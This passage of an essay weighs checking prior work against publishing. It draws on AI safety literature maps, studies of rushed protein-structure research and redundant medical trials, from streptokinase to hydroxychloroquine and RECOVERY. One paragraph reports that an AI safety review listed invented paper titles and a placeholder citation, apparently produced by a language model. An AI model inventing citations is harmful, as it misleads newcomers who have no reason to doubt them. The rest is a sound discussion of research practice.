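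Publishing a 40-day project properly takes four to eight days, or 10 to 20 percent of the project's length. That is several times as long as a one-day check for prior work, and someone who skips the check to save time will be tempted to skip the write-up for the same reason. A half-day post about a failed approach may be the best compromise, since it can stop the next team from repeating the failure.

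### Why Lawrence Chan stopped pushing for related-work sections

Lawrence Chan, who wrote the case for "touching reality" early, used to think that requiring authors to discuss earlier work would make them do their share. He is the researcher mentioned above who in 2022 began urging forum authors to write related-work sections.

Posts at the time had few of them. Nanda's post on modular arithmetic had none. John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, a theory of why different minds might form the same concepts, cited physics and statistics but not similar work in machine learning. Chan believed that many people on the forums were redoing academic work or would have benefited from knowing it. He reasoned that if they had to explain how their work differed, they would have to read at least enough to do so. He also wanted to recruit academics and get them to engage with independent safety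 research, which would be easier if forum authors followed academic customs.

Some people resented having to share credit with academics. Chan answered that a good related-work section often explains why the existing work is bad. In an unfinished draft from late 2022, he argued that the lack of citations led several people to derive the same results and left readers unsure what a post had contributed.

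By 2026 Chan had changed his mind about the remedy. Safety research had become more academic, so it needed less of a push in that direction. More importantly, related work sections weren't making people read. Authors learned some names but rarely searched systematically. As a conference reviewer, Chan saw many sections that flagrantly misrepresented the papers they cited, or that someone could have written from the abstracts alone. Language models have since made it possible to write these sections with even less reading.

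He also came to think he had misjudged the cause. Most junior researchers believe the literature matters, but many lack the skill to read it, which a rule can't give them. Chan now expects to do more good by teaching that skill or by writing literature reviews himself.

This is one experienced reviewer's impression, from a post he wrote very quickly. It is still plausible, because an editor can see whether a section exists but not whether its author read anything. A narrower requirement, such as naming the closest earlier result and running its method on the new data, might be harder to fake. Chan's doubts are also about what the author gains from writing the section. Readers can still use an accurate one, and even a lazy list of references keeps a paper connected to the rest of the literature.

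### Maps of the field

If most people search badly, a few could search for everyone. In the earlier example, a thorough review became a better option than separate one-day checks after about seven projects, and a review of the whole field could serve hundreds.

Arb Research, a consultancy, organised the third annual "shallow review" of technical AI safety at the end of 2025. The team went through every alignment paper on arXiv and every Alignment Forum post from the previous year, among other things, and kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links. It sorted them by research agenda, often with a note on what the agenda aims to do. It also listed inactive agendas, which helps anyone looking for dead ends. The team spent only about two hours on each entry and warned that it wasn't expert in most of them.

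A reader whose own group appeared in the review found that three of the group's listed outputs had working links but invented titles. A critique listed beside them didn't seem to exist, and its web address was an obvious placeholder. The reader suspected a language model was responsible and couldn't tell how many other entries had the same problem. The mistake was caught only because someone recognised their own work. A newcomer, for whom the review is most useful, would have had no reason to doubt the titles.

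In 2026, a former quantitative trader new to the field used Claude to build a database of safety papers published since 2020. They started with about 350 known papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of those, and had Claude read the 3,000 or so that it confidently classified as AI safety. Claude summarised and tagged each one, so users can search for every paper on a technique or every usable dataset. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers, and its creator used it to find datasets for another project.

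Because these maps are built from citations, they underrepresent blog posts and favour work close to the starting papers. They will miss even good work if the researcher reinvented an idea and cited nobody. They are useful for starting a quick check, but careless publishing leaves gaps in them.

### When the race to publish lowers quality

Early posts may also be less reliable. The best evidence on haste comes from *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), which studied biologists working out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The biologists deposit their results in a public database that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could measure quality separately from a paper's importance.

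One study of protein structures used facts available before a project began, such as the organism a protein came from and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how often others would cite the structure. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60 percent more likely than those at the 10th to be part of a race between teams. Researchers also finished these structures two and a half months sooner, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

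Adjusting for size and complexity, in case important proteins are harder to work out, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups that had a mission to catalogue proteins and published papers on only about a fifth of their structures. Quality fell less steeply with importance in these groups. By that comparison, competition accounted for a drop in quality of about 0.4 standard deviations.

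These groups also released their data sooner, taking an average of seven months from collecting data to depositing a structure, compared with about 20 months for everyone else. The speeds aren't directly comparable, because these groups tended to work on simpler proteins and usually had no paper to write. But the difference suggests that sharing early need not lower quality when nobody is competing for credit.

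In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Respondents planned to submit after 11 months if told that a rival was very likely, and after 17 months if told that one was unlikely. Those told that a rival was very likely also planned slightly fewer checks, with the clearest drop in additional experiments. For a thorough literature review, one of the six checks, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.25).

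Later teams repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again, but the first improvement took an average of 3.1 years. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The cost is high because a better structure usually requires a new experiment. Rough work on language models is often cheaper to repair because the next person can rerun the code with a larger sample, though they may also have to start again if the dataset is flawed.

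Some journals have tried to reduce the pressure to publish first. SIEPR's *Race to the bottom*, a 2021 summary of the research from a Stanford policy institute, describes "scoop protection", a journal's promise to consider a paper even if a rival has just published the same finding. The fear of coming second may also be somewhat exaggerated. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, though they received less attention.

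### Hurried by a date instead of a rival

A safety researcher worried about transformative AI faces a different kind of pressure from a biologist worried about a rival laboratory. If a rival finishes first, the world still gets the answer, so a researcher who cares more about the answer than the credit loses little. Such a researcher resembles the cataloguing groups, which spent slightly longer on their most important proteins. Rivals also compete most for the most promising questions, whereas the expected arrival of transformative AI puts pressure on every project.

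But deadlines can also lead to poor work. In *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018), astronomers describe rushing out papers before the next deadline for requesting telescope time. One admitted that this makes papers "a bit half-baked" but saw nothing wrong with it, because others could at least look at the data. The astronomers were also competing for the telescope, so this example doesn't separate the effect of deadlines from that of competition. Safety researchers often face both, since AI companies compete and fellowships end on fixed dates.

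Nobody seems to have repeated the survey experiment with a deadline in place of a rival, but a calculation gives some idea of how much haste a deadline could justify. The researcher in the earlier example saw an even chance of transformative AI within a year. At those odds, taking six more months (the difference between the two groups of biologists) would carry a 29 percent risk of finishing too late. An extra month would carry a risk of about 6 percent, and an extra day about 0.2 percent. A deadline that close can justify cutting months from a project, but hardly a day. The researcher also can't expect anyone to correct a mistake three years later, and so has more reason than the biologists to get the result right the first time.

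## What medicine learned from research done in a hurry

Medicine has the best-documented cases of researchers studying questions that earlier work had already answered. Trials of the same treatment usually measure the same outcome, such as deaths, so a reviewer can combine their results in date order and see when the combined result became clear. This method is called cumulative meta-analysis.

### Trials that came after the answer

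*Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992) covers 15 treatments and preventive measures for heart attacks. Its best-known example is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, which researchers tested in 33 trials between 1959 and 1988. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the pooled results already showed a statistically significant benefit, with the odds of dying about 26 percent lower. The next 25 trials enrolled 34,542 patients and barely changed the estimate. Two of those trials, GISSI and ISIS-2, account for 84 percent of these patients.

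Something similar happened in smaller trials of aprotinin, a drug that limits bleeding during heart surgery. Researchers published 64 trials between 1987 and 2002. After the twelfth, in June 1992, pooled results showed that the drug cut the odds of needing a blood transfusion by about three quarters. The other 52 trials addressed the same question, and the typical report cited only a fifth of the trials before it. According to Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin*, only 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest trial, which was 28 times the median size, and none cited the systematic reviews published in 1994 and 1997.

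The repeated trials of aprotinin left open the more serious question of whether it increased deaths, because most had fewer than 100 patients, far too few to detect a modest effect on mortality. According to *Aprotinin May Increase Mortality in Low and Intermediate Risk*, worldwide marketing of the drug stopped at the end of 2007, after a large trial suggested that it might. In 2012 a European Medicines Agency committee concluded that the benefits outweighed the risk for some bypass patients.

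Robinson and Goodman (2011), in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, checked whether this neglect was typical. Using 227 meta-analyses covering 1,523 trials, they counted how many of the earlier trials each trial's report cited. The median report cited 21 percent of them. Among the 1,101 reports with at least five earlier trials to cite, nearly half cited one or none. The median number cited was two, however many earlier trials existed. They couldn't tell why researchers left trials out, and some researchers may have considered earlier trials when planning their own without citing them.

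### Whether the researchers had missed anything

That last possibility matters a great deal for streptokinase. The ISIS-2 researchers had reviewed the earlier trials in 1982 and 1985 and had written that the drug clearly reduced deaths, but they still ran the giant trial to confirm it.

Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, think the two giant trials were justified. Retesting a pooled result after every new trial gives many chances to find significance by luck, so they used a method that requires stronger evidence while the number of patients is small. By that standard, the evidence became clear only in 1985, after both giant trials had been launched. They also doubt that anyone should have pooled the earlier trials at all. Some compared streptokinase with a placebo and others with heparin, glucose or nothing, and the largest ones counted deaths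 over periods from three weeks to six months. Boesen and Gluud work at the unit that devised the stricter method and did not register their analysis plan in advance, but their objection to pooling such different trials doesn't depend on that method.

The giant trials also changed what doctors did. According to Egger and Davey Smith (1995), in *Misleading meta-analysis*, the pooled benefit of clot-dissolving treatment became highly significant in 1977, but the treatment was not widely recommended until about ten years later, once the two trials had confirmed it. Caution about small trials is generally reasonable. *Evidence of surgical outcomes fluctuates over time* describes other treatments whose pooled benefit disappeared when large, well-designed trials arrived. The giant trials, medicine's textbook example of wasted research, may therefore have been deliberate replication by people who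 knew the literature well.

*Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* found that the share of trial reports citing a systematic review rose from 35.5 percent in 2007–2008 to 71.8 percent since 2020. But knowing about a review doesn't always stop researchers from repeating the work it covers. In *Exploring redundant research into the effect of tranexamic acid on surgical bleeding*, Ker and Roberts examined 126 trials of another drug used to reduce blood loss. The pooled result was significant after the second trial, in 1993, and by 2001 it was significant even with a correction for repeated testing. Another 98 trials followed, and researchers started more each year as the evidence got stronger.

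Ker and Roberts examined the reasons given in 118 of the reports, and in 60 percent the researchers wanted to know whether the drug also worked in other patients or other kinds of surgery. Only five reports, about 4 percent, seemed to come from researchers who had failed to take account of earlier work. Researchers may have given respectable reasons instead of their real ones, and Ker and Roberts suspect that these trials appealed to people because they were easy to run and likely to succeed. They concluded that poor quality caused more redundancy than failing to review the evidence. When they counted only the 38 well-conducted trials, the question was settled in 2008, seven years later than it seemed to be when they counted every trial.

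Every new AI model raises the question of whether an old finding still holds, as other groups of patients do in medicine. Ker and Roberts suggest asking first whether there is any biological reason to expect a different answer. A similar question is useful before repeating an experiment on a new model. But people understand language models less well than they understand bleeding, so repeating the experiment will more often be reasonable.

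### Hydroxychloroquine in 2020

Unlike those researchers, COVID-19 researchers were working under time pressure, and many of them set out to test the same malaria drug, hydroxychloroquine. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* counted 689 trials planned or begun by 9 April 2020, of which 110 tested hydroxychloroquine alone. *Open science saves lives* reported 218 registered trials of the drug under way or finished by 26 April. Fincham, Hohlfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring trial publication and research waste in COVID-19 randomised trials*, left out prevention trials and trials without randomisation, and still found 192 registered by the end of 2021.

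Most of the trials were too small to show whether the drug saved lives. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* calculates how many patients a trial needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent drop in deaths. The trial needs 2,005 patients in each group if 10 percent of untreated patients die, or 540 if 30 percent die. Yet among the trials Fincham and colleagues found with a known enrollment target, 44 percent aimed for 100 patients or fewer in total.

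Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*, obtained death counts from 26 hydroxychloroquine trials, which had a median of 95 patients. Twelve recorded no deaths. Given the death rate each trial recorded, only the British trial RECOVERY was large enough to meet the 25 percent standard by itself. Some of the small trials had other aims, such as measuring how fast patients cleared the virus, so it would be unfair to call them all failures.

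Running many small trials of the same drug can also mislead. Axfors and colleagues identified 146 randomised treatment trials of hydroxychloroquine and its close relative chloroquine. If a useless drug went through that many independent trials, three or four would show a significant benefit by chance at the usual threshold. The trials also competed for patients. *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019* reports that this had already happened in China. Of the 192 trials that Fincham and colleagues counted, 36 percent were withdrawn, suspended or stopped, and 70 percent had no public results by October 2022.

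How much of this was duplication depends on the definition. In *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?*, Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022) examined 500 trials of all kinds of treatment from the first half of 2020. They called a trial potentially redundant if an earlier one matched it in phase, purpose, patients, treatment, comparison group and main outcome. The share of potentially redundant trials rose from 4.1 percent to 81.9 percent when the comparison group and main outcome didn't have to match. Some trials differed only in whether they measured time to death or the share of patients who died. In Perez's experience, apparent duplicates nearly always turn out to differ, but in AI safety the differences could be just as minor, so anyone who measures duplication there will have to decide which differences matter.

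### Whether urgency excuses lower standards

London and Kimmelman (2020) objected to all this while it was happening, in *Against pandemic research exceptionalism*, which appeared online on 23 April. Kimmelman defined research exceptionalism as "making exceptions to well-established standards of research design, ethics and reporting" in Technology Networks' *Is Research Quality Being Compromised During the COVID-19 Pandemic?* The two argue against the view that large randomised trials are sometimes impossible or unethical in a crisis, so researchers should settle for less.

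London and Kimmelman accept that a crisis creates serious practical problems, but they argue that doctors and health systems still have to make momentous decisions, and that rigorous research can be "the most efficient way" to find out what works (quoted in McGill University's *Crises are no excuse for lowering standards of clinical research*, 2020). Starting a weak trial sooner saves no time if someone has to run a better one afterwards. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they also saw the pandemic as amplifying faults that medical research already had, a view that fits the history of aprotinin.

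Their remedy relies on institutions more than on individual restraint. In a passage reproduced in *Panics, Crises and Health Research Ethics* (2020), they want regulators and health authorities to identify the good studies, bring together enough hospitals to enrol the patients those studies need, and avoid authorising unproven treatments in the meantime. The US regulator had already authorised one such treatment, hydroxychloroquine, for emergency use in March, and it withdrew the authorisation on 15 June. In one group of 1,376 patients admitted to hospital in New York that spring, 59 percent received the drug.

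The best argument for the other side also starts from that figure. *Reflections on the Collaborative Fight Against COVID-19* describes doctors who had patients dying of pneumonia and wanted a treatment they could give at once. If they were going to prescribe hydroxychloroquine anyway, a hospital that randomised 60 patients learned more than one that gave it to everybody. The smaller trial might have been the hospital's only option if there was no large one to join, and researchers could later pool its results with others.

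Some researchers are proud of having moved fast. Abd-Elsalam and Soliman (2021), in *Response to "Randomized Controlled Trials on COVID-19 Should be Accurate and Trustworthy"*, defend an Egyptian trial that began on 23 March 2020 and ended on 1 June, with all its data available by 1 July. They point out that it was among the first to find no benefit from hydroxychloroquine. The trial had 194 patients and about 11 deaths, too few to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. By the middle of June, before the Egyptian data were complete, the RECOVERY trial had stopped enrolling patients for hydroxychloroquine, after enrolling more than 20 times as many people.

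Axfors and colleagues did pool some of the small trials. They wrote to the investigators of 83 trials and heard back from 47. With unpublished results included, they found that patients given hydroxychloroquine had about 11 percent higher odds of dying. But pooling small trials would have been a poor substitute for running large ones. Two large trials, RECOVERY and the World Health Organization's Solidarity, supplied about two thirds of the patients. The 12 unpublished hydroxychloroquine trials had 1,031 patients in total, and their combined result was compatible with anything from 37 percent lower odds of death to 34 percent higher.

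### A trial that was both fast and coordinated

RECOVERY, a trial led by the University of Oxford, began enrolling patients in March 2020. It was adaptive, meaning that the researchers could drop treatments that failed and add new ones as they went. The treatments shared a comparison group, so the researchers didn't have to recruit a new one for each drug. They had an answer on hydroxychloroquine in about three months, after comparing 1,561 patients who received the drug with 3,155 who received usual care. They also found that the steroid dexamethasone helped patients, and published that result before the one on hydroxychloroquine.

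The RECOVERY researchers gave up blinding, so patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment. The trial would therefore fail the test used by Hutchinson and colleagues, who counted a trial as well designed only if it was double-blind. Blinding matters less here than in a trial of pain relief, because knowing the treatment is unlikely to change whether someone counts a patient as dead, and Axfors and colleagues cite evidence that blinding makes little difference to mortality results. London and Kimmelman are right that urgency doesn't excuse a trial too small to answer its question, but it can excuse leaving out a safeguard that would hardly affect the answer. Similarly, it can excuse a researcher who does a quick check for prior work instead of a thorough review.

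A trial like this is hard to copy where hospitals don't work together. Hutchinson and colleagues found that about 70 percent of trials with an American site recruited patients on schedule, compared with 82 percent of trials without one. They suspect that competition between trials in a fragmented health system was partly to blame. Even trials designed to coordinate research by taking on new treatments multiplied. Researchers around the world began 16 of them between 2001 and 2019, and registered 58 for COVID-19 alone from January 2020 to May 2021.

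### Reviews made in a hurry

When people need to summarise research quickly, they usually do a rapid review, which shortens the search or other steps. Evidence on shortened searches suggests that a rapid review usually reaches the same conclusion as a full one. In what they called a rapid meta-analysis, Axfors and colleagues looked only at deaths and postponed a close examination of each trial, but put their effort into getting unpublished data that a standard search would have missed.

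Reviewers also repeated each other's work. *Duplication and nonregistration of COVID‐19 systematic reviews* found ten reviews of hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine from the first half of 2020, with a median of seven studies each. Of the 31 reviews it examined, on various treatments, two cited the urgency of the crisis as the reason for not registering a plan. Registration wouldn't necessarily have prevented the overlap, since Beresford, Walker and Stewart (2022) report in *Extent and nature of duplication in PROSPERO using COVID-19-related registrations* that duplicate questions became apparent within the main public register of reviews.

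A living review, which one team keeps updating as results come in, avoids some of this. By September 2020 one such review, *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19*, had enough data from seven trials to reject the idea that hydroxychloroquine cut deaths by 20 percent. Anyone planning another trial could then use that finding if they checked the review.

### How far the comparison goes

Medical trials put people at risk. Patients in the later streptokinase trials who didn't get the drug missed a treatment that worked, and patients in the hydroxychloroquine trials took a drug that may have harmed them. Most experiments on language models don't harm anyone in this way, so the ethical case against carelessly repeating them is much weaker.

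Trials are also far larger than a typical machine learning experiment, so more searching is worthwhile before starting one. On the invented numbers used earlier, a 15-day review wasn't worth doing for a single 40-day project, but it would gain almost nine days on a trial that occupies its team for 250. The usual requirement of a systematic review before a trial is sensible in medicine, but it is weak evidence about what to do before an experiment that takes an afternoon.

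A second trial of the same drug in similar patients adds to the number of people studied, and even a trial stopped early can contribute. Repetition often lacks this benefit in AI safety, where a researcher who needs a larger sample of a language model's answers can usually just send more prompts. If two safety teams use different models, datasets and measures of success, nobody can simply add their results together.

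The biggest difference between the two cases is that the aprotinin researchers missed past work, while the COVID-19 researchers failed to coordinate present work. The aprotinin researchers could have found a clear answer in a library. In April 2020 nobody could have found one about hydroxychloroquine, because hardly any trials had finished. *Reflections on the Collaborative Fight Against COVID-19*, written that September, cites a count showing that only 30 of 1,840 registered COVID-19 trials had reported results. Reading more papers would not have prevented most of the overlap among these trials.

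Some of the duplication came later. Fincham and colleagues found eight trials of hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, about 4 percent of the total, registered after February 2021, when a Cochrane review advised against running any more. This is a low estimate of what a search could have stopped, because RECOVERY's finding had been public since the previous summer.

Medicine has public registers that list trials before they finish, so a researcher in late April 2020 could have seen that 200 others were studying the same drug. Many began anyway, and other teams never registered their studies. AI safety seems to have no comparable register, so researchers have to ask around, as Perez advises. Asking helps only if the teams then act on any overlap they find.

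To address this problem, Hutchinson and colleagues recommend a prospective meta-analysis, in which separate teams agree beforehand on which outcomes to measure so that their results can be combined. Safety researchers face the same problem when a new AI model comes out, and they could do something similar by agreeing to test their methods on one shared dataset. Reaching that agreement would take an hour's conversation, and no team would have to give up its project.
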